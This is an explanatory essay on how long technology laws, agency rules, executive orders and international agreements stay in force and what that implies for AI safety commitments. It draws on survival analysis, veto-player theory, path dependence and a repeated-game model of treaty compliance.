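# How long national technology rules last, and what that implies for AI safety commitments

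## What it means for a rule to last

Governments control new technologies with rules ranging from constitutional clauses to informal pledges, and they often change or abandon those rules later. A rule's durability is how long it stays in force and keeps its practical effect. Durability matters for artificial intelligence because many proposals for making advanced AI safer depend on long-term promises, such as a promise to test powerful models before release. The government that makes such a promise will usually leave office within a few years, and its successors will decide whether to keep it. Most rules on advanced AI date from 2023 or later, so they are too recent to show whether later governments tend to keep them. The closest available evidence comes from older rules on cryptocurrency, gene editing and the internet. None of these technologies is quite like AI, but many of the legislatures,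 agencies and courts that dealt with them would also deal with an AI agreement.

The definition has two parts because a law can stay in force for forty years while amendments change it beyond recognition. The political scientist Forrest Maltzman built a research project around this difference, noting in *Collaborative Research* (2010) that some laws end quickly, many persist for decades, and some undergo major changes of character. Durability is not good in itself, because a rule that fits its technology badly does more harm the longer it lasts.

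### Six ways to undo a rule

A reversal is a change that removes or inverts a rule's main effect. A government reverses a rule when it lifts a ban or when it bans something its predecessor allowed. Small corrections do not count as reversals.

Suppose a parliament passes a law that requires AI developers to report their safety tests to a new inspectorate. The law could lose its effect in six ways. Most simply, a later parliament could repeal it. That parliament could instead amend the law to cover only models larger than any in existence. A court could annul it on the grounds that the constitution leaves such matters to the provinces. If the law had a five-year limit, parliament could let it expire. Parliament could also postpone the start date by a year, and then perhaps by another. Finally, the law could go unenforced if the government stopped paying the inspectors and developers stopped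 sending reports, even though its text had not changed.

The boundaries between these routes are unclear. A two-month delay is routine and an indefinite delay is a reversal, so an observer has to decide how long a delay must last before it counts as a reversal.

### Who can undo what

Who can undo a rule, and how, depends on its legal form, or instrument. In the United States, the hardest instrument to undo is the Constitution. An amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. Congress can repeal a statute the same way it passes one, with a majority in each house and the president's signature, or with two-thirds of each house to override a veto. In practice, most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Political scientists call each of these hurdles a veto point. Courts can also strike down a statute.

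Federal agencies write rules under powers from Congress, and these rules rank below statutes. An agency must usually publish a proposal, take public comments and publish the final text at least thirty days before it takes effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Responses to Midnight Rulemaking* (2025) explains that an agency must normally follow the same steps to repeal a rule. It must also give a court good reasons for the change, address earlier findings that contradict it and consider people who relied on the old rule. Judges treat a long postponement as an amendment or repeal, because an agency could otherwise use delay to end a rule without formally repealing it.

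Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel a recent agency rule by a fast-track vote if the president signs, and the agency may not then issue substantially the same rule without new authority from Congress. The act also covers rules from the last months of the previous administration. *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025*, published in The Regulatory Review, reports that Congress and President Trump used the act a record 22 times that year. An American agency rule is therefore hard to undo in most years but much easier to undo just after a change of government.

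Agency guidance, in which an agency explains how it reads the law or plans to use its powers, is weaker. The agency can usually withdraw it without any public procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024). Executive orders, the president's formal instructions to the government, last only as long as presidents want them to. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) describes how, between 1993 and 2009, three new presidents in a row undid the previous president's order on what federal contractors had to tell employees about joining unions. A voluntary pledge is weaker still. The company or government that made it can drop it without asking anyone, though with some embarrassment.

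The European Union has founding treaties instead of a constitution. Member states must agree unanimously to revise them, and amendments under the ordinary procedure take effect only once every state has ratified them, according to *Revision of EU treaties*, a summary on the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex. Most EU statutes begin as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from member governments, must then agree on a single text, according to the Council's *Ordinary legislative procedure*. A repeal follows the same steps. Parliament generally cannot start one itself, though in June 2022 it asked for a treaty change that would give it a general right to initiate laws. An election in one member country changes only one seat in the Council, so EU statutes stay in force.

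The nearest EU equivalent of an American agency rule is the delegated act. Article 290 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* allows a statute to give the Commission power to supplement or amend the statute's non-essential parts. The Commission can replace a delegated act with another unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke that power. The EU's Court of Justice can annul statutes and delegated acts. The Commission can revise its guidance alone. The EU has no close equivalent of an executive order.

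China's formal thresholds are lower. The constitution, in the text held by the legal database CYRILLA, requires the votes of two-thirds of the deputies of the National People's Congress for an amendment and a simple majority for a law. The Congress's Standing Committee, a smaller body that meets through the year, can also pass most statutes by majority, and the president cannot veto laws passed by either body. A bill usually goes through three reviews over six to fourteen months, according to the legislative tracking site NPC Observer, but one review is enough in an emergency or for a partial amendment that has broad agreement.

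The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) requires the same procedure to repeal a statute as to enact one. The Congress and its Standing Committee may also suspend parts of a statute for a set time and area. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations signed by the premier. Ministries issue rules signed by their ministers, and the State Council may change or annul any rule it finds inappropriate. Notices and other guidance from ministries fall outside these procedures, so the issuing ministry can usually withdraw them.

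The law does not list any court among the bodies that may annul a law or regulation. The Supreme People's Court can only ask the Standing Committee to review a regulation, so the route through the courts, one of the six, is almost closed. Article 3 places all legislation under the leadership of the Communist Party, which suggests that the number of formal votes and reviews is a poor guide to how long a rule will last in China, and that the party leadership's wishes probably matter more.

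### Agreements between countries

International commitments also differ in strength, and both international and domestic law govern how a country leaves them. Under international law, a government may leave a binding agreement under the agreement's own terms or with the consent of all the other parties. Many agreements require advance notice. The North Atlantic Treaty, the basis of the NATO alliance, requires one year. Domestic law determines who within the country may decide to leave.

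The United States can usually leave a treaty more easily than it can repeal a statute, even though joining a treaty is harder than passing a statute. Joining requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, but leaving usually does not. The Constitution does not specify who can withdraw from a treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), presidents and Congress usually shared the decision in the nineteenth century, but presidents came to make it alone during the twentieth. Congress first restricted this by statute in 2023, and only for NATO, which the president may not leave without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. Three years earlier, the Justice Department's lawyers had argued that Congress has no power to impose such limits. Courts have dismissed the challenges that reached them without deciding who is right. The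 most recent unilateral withdrawal was President Trump's from the UN climate convention, which, as Lawfare noted, the Senate had approved unanimously in 1992.

Most binding US agreements are executive agreements, which the president makes without the two-thirds vote that a treaty needs. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2018) sorts them by legal basis. If a president made the agreement under the office's own constitutional powers, a successor can end it alone. If the agreement is based on a statute, Congress can set conditions for ending it in that statute. Scholars disagree about whether a president alone can end an agreement that Congress approved only after it was made.

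A nonbinding commitment, such as a summit declaration, creates no legal duty, so a government can abandon it at any time without breaking international law. Other governments may still retaliate politically. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), a 2022 change to the reporting law requires the U.S. secretary of state to send Congress the text of nonbinding instruments likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy. Instruments made under military or intelligence authorities are exempt. Reporting makes commitments more visible, but governments can still abandon them just as easily.

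China's law, as written, treats joining and leaving agreements more alike. Under the National People's Congress' treaty procedure law, *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (1990), the Standing Committee decides on both ratifying and abrogating treaties and important agreements, and withdrawal from any agreement follows the procedure for concluding it. For lesser agreements, the State Council or a single ministry can make the decision. In the EU, the Council concludes agreements with other countries, often with Parliament's consent, and also decides whether to leave them.

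### Hazard rates and half-lives

A rule's legal form shows how hard it is to undo, but not how often governments undo rules of that kind. To study that, researchers use survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for estimating how long things last and what affects how long they last. *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (Ragusa and Birkhead, 2015) explains that epidemiologists use these methods to study how long patients survive an illness, and applies them to acts of Congress.

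The central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance that a rule still in force ends in a given year. If 100 hypothetical rules have a hazard rate of 5% a year, five end in the first year and 5% of the remaining 95 end in the second, leaving about 90. After *t* years, 100 × 0.95ᵗ rules remain, so about 60 are left after ten years. A survival curve plots the number remaining against the rules' age. The half-life is the age by which half the rules have ended. In this example, 0.95ᵗ = 0.5 gives *t* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.95, or about 13.5 years.

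Small differences in the yearly rate add up to large ones over a decade or two:

| Yearly hazard | Left after 10 years, of 100 | Left after 20 years, of 100 | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82 | 67 | 34.3 years |
| 5% | 60 | 36 | 13.5 years |
| 10% | 35 | 12 | 6.6 years |
| 20% | 11 | 1 | 3.1 years |

The hazard can change as a rule ages. Suppose 100 rules face a 15% hazard in each of their first two years, perhaps because a new government is repealing its predecessor's rules, and 2% a year after that. About 61 remain after ten years, almost the same as with a steady 5% hazard. The ten-year figure alone doesn't show that the half-life is now about 20 years, or that a rule that survives its second year has a good chance of lasting a generation.

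When a study ends, the full lifespan of any rule still in force is unknown. A law from 2023 that is still in force today has lasted at least three years, but nobody knows how much longer it will last. Leaving such laws out would make rules look shorter-lived than they are, because the sample would include only rules that had ended. Survival analysis includes them and counts each one for the years in which researchers could observe it. Nearly all the evidence on AI rules comes from rules that are still in force.

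### What the counts miss

The accuracy of a hazard rate depends on the record of when rules ended, but a rule can stay on the books after it has stopped working. For example, the U.S. Congress can forbid an agency to spend money on enforcing a rule. The rule then remains legally in force, though the Congressional Research Service notes that its practical status is unclear. The spending ban normally lapses with the budget period, so enforcement may resume a year later. A researcher who counts repeals would record no change. Counts based on legal texts therefore tend to overstate how long rules last, and correcting them requires evidence about inspections, fines or compliance, which is much harder to collect.

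The opposite error is to treat every repeal as a failure. Ragusa and Birkhead found that Congress often repeals wartime laws soon after the war ends, and such a law may have lasted exactly as long as it was needed. The useful check is whether the problem still existed when the rule ended. People will often dispute this for AI rules, because those who disagree about the danger will disagree about whether it has passed.

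The choice of cases can also greatly distort estimates of how often rules are reversed. No official publication catalogues repeals by Congress, so Ragusa and Birkhead compiled their list from historical newspapers and reference works. They say it includes some of the most contentious and long-running disputes in national policy. Newspapers give less coverage to quiet repeals and almost none to rules that simply stay in force. Someone who gathers 25 famous technology laws and finds that governments reversed 20 of them might report a failure rate of 80%. If those were the only reversals among 400 laws, most of which nobody wrote about, the true rate would be 5%. Case histories can show how reversals happen and who pushes for them, but estimating how often they happen requires a list that someone drew up before knowing how each rule fared.

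## Theories of why rules and agreements last

Counting repeals shows how often rules end, but not why some outlast others. Political scientists and legal scholars have offered several explanations, each with different implications for which rules are likely to end and when. Most concern domestic politics, but pressure from rival countries also matters, especially for AI.

### Who has to agree to a change

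Suppose the strictness of a safety rule is a number from 0 to 10, now set at 5, and changing it requires the consent of a president and a legislature. The president's ideal is 3, the legislature's is 8, and each accepts any change that brings the rule closer to its ideal. The president would accept anything between 1 and 5, and the legislature anything above 5, so the rule stays at 5 although neither likes it. Then an election produces a legislature whose ideal is 2. Both would now accept anything between 1 and 5, so a single vote could cut the rule's strictness from 5 to nearly 1.

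*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) builds a general theory from this logic. A "veto player" is any person or group that must agree to a change, such as a president, a chamber or a party in a coalition. The "winset" is the set of alternatives that can defeat the current policy, and a larger winset means the policy is more exposed. In the example, the winset was empty before the election and ran from 1 to 5 afterwards.

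The winset shrinks as veto players become more numerous, as their positions move apart and as each one becomes more united internally. Unity matters because a divided chamber can form a majority in many different ways, so more proposals can pass it. A list of veto points can mislead because it leaves out the distance between the players' positions. Two chambers and a presidency controlled by one like-minded party may delay a repeal hardly longer than a single chamber would.

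Tsebelis takes no side on whether stability is good, since people who dislike the current policy will want a system that can change it quickly. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes the predominant view that countries with more veto players are better at committing to a policy and worse at adapting it. This trade-off is a problem for AI rules. For example, a rule that covers models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power needs revision as training methods improve, but the veto players who can block its repeal can also block the revision.

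The theory predicts that reversals will cluster in periods when like-minded people hold every veto point, particularly when they have just replaced people who disagreed with them. Ragusa and Birkhead's study of repeals by Congress bears directly on this prediction. The theory also predicts that executive orders, which one person can revoke, will end most often. However, it takes the veto players' preferences as given, and a rule can change them.

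### Rules that create their own supporters

*When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) shows that policies shape politics as well as result from it. This effect, called policy feedback, works partly by giving people a reason to organize and the means to do so. In one example, drawn from the work of the sociologist Theda Skocpol, Civil War veterans organized to demand better pensions after Congress had made their pensions more generous. Similarly, where governments let trade unions run unemployment funds, workers had a practical reason to join, and union membership rose quickly and then held at a higher level.

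Feedback can also create opponents. Many American regulatory laws of the early 1970s covered companies in many industries. Pierson cited the political scientist David Vogel's account that this made executives more aware of their common interests and led them to form or revive lobbying organizations that represented business as a whole. A law covering every company that uses AI might have the same effect. Most companies would have no reason to fight a law limited to a few leading developers, though those developers would be rich and well organized. Pierson conceded that such cases were only illustrations and that nobody knew how common feedback effects were.

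Pierson (2000) used the term path dependence to explain why early choices become hard to reverse. New institutions are expensive to set up, and people learn to work with them, invest in skills that suit them and expect others to do the same, so leaving becomes harder over time. Politicians' short time horizons strengthen the effect, because they would face the difficulties of a switch now, while the benefits might come after they leave office. Organized groups can also last a long time. Of 40 very large American voluntary associations founded before 1900, 19 kept roughly 1% or more of the population as members for at least fifty years.

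Some reforms never acquire defenders. *Reforms at Risk* (2008), by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, examines what happened to major American reforms after they became law. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks, but the interests that had lobbied for them remained, and Congress went on to add new tax breaks. Airline deregulation lasted. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) attributes this partly to deregulation making the industry less united, which reduced the political pressure to bring back the old cartel.

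Path dependence implies that the chance of a rule ending in any given year should fall as the rule ages, and fall fastest where an identifiable group earns its living from the rule. A requirement to test AI models would be safer from repeal once testing companies and compliance staff depended on it for income. It would remain vulnerable at any age if it benefited only people who didn't know it had protected them from an accident.

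### Agencies beyond the next majority's reach

Legislators who expect to lose power can also protect a rule by choosing who runs it. The political scientist Terry Moe argued that the expectation of losing power explains much of the clumsy design of American agencies. A group in power knows that its opponents may later control the agency, so it writes detailed limits into the law even if they make the agency slower. The opponents often have enough votes to demand concessions, which they use to add restrictions that weaken the agency further.

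McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989) focused on the procedures a statute can impose on an agency, such as requiring it to announce its plans, consult particular groups and collect particular evidence before it acts. These steps warn the law's original supporters when the agency is drifting from the bargain behind the law, and may give them grounds to sue. Levinson and Sachs describe this as one way a temporary majority can "stack the deck" in favor of its preferred outcomes.

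The AI inspectorate in the earlier example could have a director with a fixed term, an income from fees and a duty to publish test results, but a later parliament could still rewrite the statute. Independence from politicians also doesn't guarantee independence from industry. Pierson notes that a group gains influence over a policy when it controls the information and skilled staff the policy depends on. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on developers for both.

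One could test this argument by comparing similar rules that were in force during the same change of government. If it is right, enforcement should weaken less under an independent agency with its own income than under a ministry. The difference would show more in inspections and fines than in repeal dates.

### Formal and informal entrenchment

Levinson and Sachs count a policy as entrenched only if some obstacle stops a present majority from changing it. Laws against murder have lasted for centuries, but they are not entrenched in this sense because people still want them. Entrenchment can be formal, as when a constitution requires a supermajority to amend it. American legislatures cannot lawfully make an ordinary statute unrepealable, so politicians who want one to last usually need informal methods.

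Levinson and Sachs identify three such methods: strengthening allies or weakening opponents, changing who belongs to the political community, and moving decisions to a friendlier institution. They imagine a coalition that wants lasting climate rules but expects to lose power soon. It could create tradable emissions permits, whose owners would then defend the system. It could also drive polluting industries abroad, where they would have less say in domestic politics, or give broad powers to a sympathetic environmental agency.

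Physical changes can also make a policy last. In an example that Levinson and Sachs take from two other legal scholars, a legislature wants to keep bicycles out of a park for good. It cannot pass an unrepealable ban, but it can replace the concrete paths with gravel. Opponents of regulation could similarly sign contracts that oblige the state to compensate companies for the cost of any future rules, which would make those rules very expensive to adopt.

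The standard American example is Social Security, the public pension program that began in 1935. No special procedure protects it, but it turned older Americans into a powerful interest group. President Franklin Roosevelt intended this and said that "no damn politician" could ever scrap the program. But Levinson and Sachs accept that it may have lasted simply because most people still support it. This is a problem for the whole theory, because either entrenchment or popularity can make a law last.

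Opinion data could help distinguish informally entrenched rules from merely popular ones. An informally entrenched rule should survive after most voters have turned against it, while a merely popular one should not. If a rule has formal protection but no organized defenders, its text should survive while courts and officials reinterpret it until it has little effect. Entrenchment is also a problem for democracy because it lets past majorities overrule present ones.

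### Pressure from abroad

Companies, investors and researchers can move, so a government that regulates more strictly than its neighbors risks losing them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) documents how often AI companies make this argument. In 2025, OpenAI told the British government that investment and talent would go to places whose rules encouraged AI development. In a survey by the industry group Tech Nation, 43% of British founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. Considering a move doesn't commit founders to it, so the survey is weak evidence that companies will leave, but it can still influence ministers.

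Rival powers also fear losing a technological race. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. If each power drops safeguards to get ahead of the other, neither gains a lasting advantage and both become less safe, a result he calls mutually assured deregulation. In 2025, President Trump rescinded his predecessor's AI order on the grounds that it threatened American technological leadership. China's 2023 rules on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) dropped the draft's general licensing requirement but kept security assessments and strict controls on content.

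Abiri argues that this policy makes sense only under three assumptions, all of them false: that a burst of speed creates a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

He cites a public ranking, in which people compare chatbots' answers, as evidence against a lasting lead. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. He attributes this to falling costs, open publication of models and researchers changing jobs. The figures somewhat overstate how much the gap narrowed, because some of the tests he cites were becoming too easy to distinguish strong models. In late 2026 the best Chinese open models were still some months behind the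 best American models.

Abiri's evidence on delay is mixed. Britain's financial regulator created a "sandbox" in which companies test new products under supervision, and participants raised about 15% more funding. However, the regulator chose the participants, so they may have been stronger companies to begin with. Median American drug review times fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress introduced company fees and other reforms, but this is better evidence that regulators should be well funded than that regulation is harmless. Abiri also points out that China regulates AI, and that a mandatory security assessment there held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months. This undercuts the claim that Chinese developers face no rules, but it also shows that rules can delay developers. He accepts that badly designed rules do harm, but argues that design matters far more than whether a government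 regulates at all.

On security, he argues that deregulation removes the tools governments need to deal with each danger as it arises. In the near term, they would lose labeling and liability rules that limit disinformation. Within a few years, they would lack the checks that keep AI from helping people make biological weapons. Later, they might face systems that nobody can control or recall. Developing AI capabilities first would not help much if rivals gained the same capabilities months later, without safeguards.

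People who favor looser rules can accept much of this and still disagree. A lead of a few months could grow if each generation of AI helps to build the next, and AI already does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. Some argue that democracies should reach the most powerful systems first so that authoritarian governments do not set the terms for everyone else. Others say that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models, which strict rules might delay. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri cites, argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. The main disagreement is whether a short lead can become permanent. If it can, even a modest delay has serious consequences, and evidence from drugs or banking is of little use in judging rules for AI.

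How long rules last depends more on what governments believe than on whether they are right. A minister who thinks a rival is catching up has a reason to loosen rules even if doing so brings no advantage. Governments are therefore likely to loosen AI rules soon after a rival visibly succeeds or deregulates, starting with the rules that are most expensive for companies that can relocate. Rules that rivals adopt together are likely to last longer.

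### The cycle in finance

Governments have tightened and loosened financial rules for much longer than they have regulated AI. The U.S. Congress separated commercial from investment banking in 1933, after a wave of bank failures, and removed most of the separation in 1999. It passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis, and eased it for many small and mid-sized banks in 2018. *The Case for Targeted Deregulation of Finance* (Zetzsche, 2026) describes a more recent turn towards deregulation in the United States and Europe. Zetzsche traces the European turn to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's promise in March 2023 to cut reporting burdens and to the European elections of June 2024. A report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, added to the pressure to deregulate. Zetzsche supports deregulation if it is targeted.

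Salience is a plausible explanation for the cycle. A crash makes strict rules popular. In the calm years that follow, banks and their customers still see the costs of the rules, but nobody sees the crises they prevented. Abiri cites estimates that Dodd-Frank raised the banking sector's expenses by more than $50 billion a year, and 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs. When politicians loosen the rules after a quiet decade, they may have forgotten the danger, or they may have learned which rules were not worth their cost, and the lack of crises does not show which.

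This cycle conflicts with the prediction from path dependence that a rule's hazard rate should fall as the rule ages and gains defenders. If support fades as people forget the crisis, the rate should instead rise until the next crash. Both patterns may exist within one field. American deposit insurance also dates from 1933 and has lasted, probably because every depositor benefits from it, while the limits on banks' activities had fewer defenders.

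Digital rules may follow the cycle less regularly. A bank failure is sudden and easy to recognize, while harm from an online platform or an AI system can build up slowly and have disputed causes, so stricter rules could return late. Rules for the most serious AI risks are meant to prevent disasters, so waiting for one to restore support would defeat their purpose.

### A repeated game between two states

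A simple model shows how these pressures affect an international agreement. Two states agree to limit AI development and decide in every period whether to comply. Each gets a payoff *R* per period while both comply. A state that cheats gets a larger payoff *T* per period until the other detects it, *k* periods later. The agreement then ends permanently, and each state gets *P* per period, which is less than *R*. The discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period. A state that cares little about the future has a low *d*.

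A state that always complies gets *R* + *dR* + *d*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *d*). Cheating yields *T* for *k* periods and *P* ever after, worth [*T*(1 − *dᵏ*) + *Pdᵏ*]/(1 − *d*). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

*dᵏ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

Let *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *d* = 0.9. If *T* = 5, the right-hand side is 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ about 0.48, the agreement holds if detection takes six periods or fewer. Suppose a new government then takes office that cares more about winning the race, and *T* rises to 8. The right-hand side rises to 0.71, and the longest tolerable delay falls to three periods. An inspection system that takes four to six periods to detect a violation is now too slow, although neither the treaty nor the technology has changed.

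A loss from breaking the agreement can restore part of the margin. Suppose a state that cheats immediately suffers a one-off loss of 10, perhaps because it must replace equipment designed for monitored use. The tolerable delay then rises from three periods to five. If the loss comes only on detection, as it would with trade sanctions, the state discounts it and the tolerable delay is four periods.

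| *T* | Exit cost | Minimum *dᵏ* | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 0.50 | 6 periods |
| 8 | none | 0.71 | 3 periods |
| 8 | 10, on cheating | 0.57 | 5 periods |
| 8 | 10, on detection | 0.63 | 4 periods |

Short time horizons are just as damaging. With *T* back at 5 and no exit cost, a government with *d* = 0.7 would comply only if detection took a single period. Faster verification, such as through monitoring built into AI chips, would help by reducing *k*.

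The model omits the possibility of a decisive lead. It assumes that a cheater's payoff falls to *P* once it is caught, but a few months of secret work might leave the cheater permanently ahead. If its payoff after the collapse were higher than *R*, cheating would be the better choice however quickly the other side noticed. Abiri and his opponents disagree about whether leads last in this way, and no choice of numbers in the model can settle that question.

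In the model, cheating is also secret, but a government that has lost interest may leave openly, in which case detection doesn't affect its decision. Suppose it values open racing at 3.5 per period and compliance at 3. Leaving gains it 0.5 per period, worth 5 in total, so a loss of 10 from leaving would keep it in. If it values open racing at 4.5, the gain is worth 15 and it leaves.

The game also simplifies real agreements. Inspectors may raise false alarms, and permanent collapse after one would punish states that had complied. The threat of permanent collapse may not be believable, because both states would gain by restarting the agreement. If a cheater expects quick renegotiation, it has less to lose, and the tolerable delays are shorter than the table shows.

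## Statistical studies of how long laws survive

Path dependence implies that rules become less likely to be undone as they age, while the cycle in finance suggests that they become more vulnerable until the next crisis. Researchers have tested these predictions mostly on laws passed by the US Congress, and their results depend heavily on what they count as the end of a law. Congress amends far more laws than it repeals, and a president's order can remain formally in force for decades after it has served its purpose.

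### Amendments and the coalitions behind laws

In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) estimated how political conditions at the passage of significant acts of Congress affected the chance of later amendment. They found that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than laws written by strong, united ones. Amendment was more likely if Congress had passed the law under divided government, when the president's party does not control both chambers, or while the House and Senate were ideologically far apart.

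A united coalition can write the law it wants and protect it against later changes, while a mixed coalition usually has to accept provisions that some of its members dislike and may try to remove once the balance of power shifts. Maltzman and Shipan also argue that complex laws change more often because nobody knows at the start what effects they will have. Most laws on AI have this uncertainty.

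A follow-up project, whose final report appears in the grants database Grantome, also found that Congress amended laws from periods of divided government sooner. The researchers pointed out that a company that expects Congress to rewrite a law soon has little reason to invest in complying with it. An AI developer might put off hiring a testing team for that reason, and the law would then have less effect even if Congress never amended it.

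Both studies counted amendments that strengthen a law the same as amendments that weaken it, so neither measured reversals. A testing law that Congress tightened twice would look less durable than one it never amended. The findings show that Congress revisits compromise laws sooner, but not that opponents of those laws then win.

### How often federal programs end

Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) found in *After Enactment* that Congress often restructured or ended federal programs and made large changes to their budgets, contrary to the prevailing view that such programs almost never die. Their data covered all 2,059 programs established between 1971 and 2003, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Programs were at greater risk when the parties' strength in Congress had changed a lot since their creation. For example, terminations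 jumped in the first year of Ronald Reagan's presidency.

During its first ten years, a program in the study had a 4% to 5% chance each year of ending or changing substantially, and a 1% chance each year of ending outright, according to a podcast transcript from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. About 15% of programs ended within twenty years.

These figures imply that the hazard rate falls with age. At 1% a year, about 90 of 100 programs remain after ten years. If 85 remain after twenty, the rate in the second decade was only about 0.6% a year. The rate also depends heavily on whether changes are counted as well as endings. At 4% to 5% a year, Congress would change or end 34 to 40 of every 100 programs in their first decade, but end only about ten.

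A falling rate fits the theory of path dependence, but it doesn't prove that any program became safer as it aged. Suppose 50 of 100 programs have weak support and a constant hazard of 10% a year, while the other 50 have strong support and a constant hazard of 1%. The average hazard is 5.5% at first. After ten years, about 17 weak programs and 45 strong ones remain, and the average has dropped to 3.5%. After twenty years it is 2.2%. The average falls because most of the weak programs have ended, even though each program's own risk stays the same. A ten-year-old AI law would therefore be more likely to survive the next year than a new one, but keeping a weak law in force for ten years wouldn't necessarily make it strong.

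### Why outright repeal is rare

Ragusa and Birkhead's *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (2015) is the best source on major repeals. It catalogues 89 repeals between 1877 and 2012, about 1.3 per two-year Congress, and uses survival analysis to find out what made repeal more likely.

Part of the result fits Tsebelis's theory of veto players. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, a summary of the research, reports that repeals became more likely as the coalition behind a law lost its seats and Congress moved to the left or right. They became less likely when the House and Senate were far apart. Disagreement between the chambers when a law passes therefore seems to make the law more fragile, while disagreement that develops later seems to protect it.

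Party strength had the largest effects. Repeals were most common when the majority party was cohesive, meaning its members seldom voted against one another, and had recently won control after a long time in the minority. A party returning to power has a backlog of laws it wants to undo and has often campaigned on undoing them. Cohesion also had a larger effect in such a party. The model predicts that a one-standard-deviation rise in cohesion would roughly triple the probability of repeal (a 208% increase) for the Republican majority that took over Congress in 1995. Greater cohesion made no difference for a party that had controlled both chambers for the previous decade.

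Tripling a small chance of repeal still leaves it small, for example raising it from 1% to about 3%. The estimate also relies on few episodes, because only a handful of majorities in those 135 years had waited so long for power.

In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa finds that one party's control of the presidency and both chambers only weakly predicts repeal. Ragusa gives several reasons why repealing a law is harder than passing a new one. The sponsors of a new AI bill, for example, could win votes by raising the size of model it covers or adding research money for a senator's state. A repeal only restores the earlier position, so its sponsors have much less to trade. Some groups also benefit from the existing law and will fight to keep it, while the gains from repeal are often spread thinly across the population. Finally, the party that passed the law will defend it as part of its reputation,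 even if the law has obvious faults.

Ragusa and Birkhead sorted every bill introduced in Congress over sixty years into repeals, amendments, reauthorizations, spending bills and new laws. After adjusting for other features of the bills, they found that repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber. They also found little evidence that Congress repealed laws to fix defective policies. If that holds for technology laws, a badly designed AI rule may stay in force for years, and working well would do little to protect a rule from repeal.

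Ragusa reports that repeal is most likely within about ten years of passage and much less likely after that. According to the Niskanen Center transcript, the risk initially rises after the president signs the law, probably because the people who passed it are still in power. The ten-year window describes an average, and Congress sometimes repeals much older laws. Ragusa's examples from the Republican Congresses of the 1990s include the repeal of the national speed limit after 21 years, a welfare program after 61 and the separation of commercial from investment banking after 66.

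After the 2024 elections, Ragusa applied these findings to two 2022 laws, one subsidizing semiconductor factories and the other clean energy. Republicans had opposed both and now controlled the whole federal government, but Ragusa predicted that outright repeal would be difficult. The subsidies had powerful recipients, and 18 House Republicans had asked their leader not to repeal the energy tax credits prematurely. In July 2025, Congress passed a budget law that ended or shortened many of those credits but left the rest of the 2022 energy law in place, so a count of repeals would miss much of the change.

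### Three campaigns for repeal

Studies of completed repeals leave out the attempts that failed. Mayhew and Yan's *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (2025) examines the controversies behind the three largest campaigns since 1900 to repeal domestic measures passed by Congress. They chose the cases based partly on Ragusa and Birkhead's count of *New York Times* articles containing both "Congress" and "repeal", and partly on whether a major party had called for repeal in its election platform.

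The only successful campaign was against Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, which had the strongest formal protection of the measures because it was part of the Constitution. It lasted less than fifteen years after the states ratified it in 1919. Many states stopped cooperating well before it ended. New York passed its own enforcement law in 1921, provided no money for it and repealed it two years later.

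The second campaign targeted a clause of the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 that lets states ban contracts requiring workers to join or pay a union. Nine Democratic platforms between 1948 and 1980 called for repealing all or part of the act. The clause survived, and 26 states had such bans by 2023.

The third was the Republican campaign against the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. It failed in 2017 even though Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency. Ragusa and Birkhead (2020), in *Congress in Reverse*, attribute the failure to divisions within the party. By their other measure, Republicans were also not newly in power, because they already held both chambers. Congress did reduce the penalty for going without insurance to zero. Meanwhile, the number of states refusing to expand Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, fell from 22 in 2015 to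 ten by early 2024.

In each case opinion divided geographically, roughly between urban and rural states, and decisions by the states changed the national law's effect. A national AI law that relied on state inspectors could weaken in the same way as Prohibition. Prohibition also had a nonpartisan origin, which suggests that cross-party support at the start does not rule out a later campaign for repeal. However, Mayhew and Yan chose extreme controversies, so one success in three cases does not show how often ordinary campaigns succeed.

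### Executive orders

If Tsebelis's theory is right, executive orders should end more often than other rules. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) tested what affects the survival of orders issued between 1937 and 2013. Orders were more likely to end when the sitting president was politically distant from the one who had signed them, or when they had been signed while one party held the presidency and both chambers of Congress.

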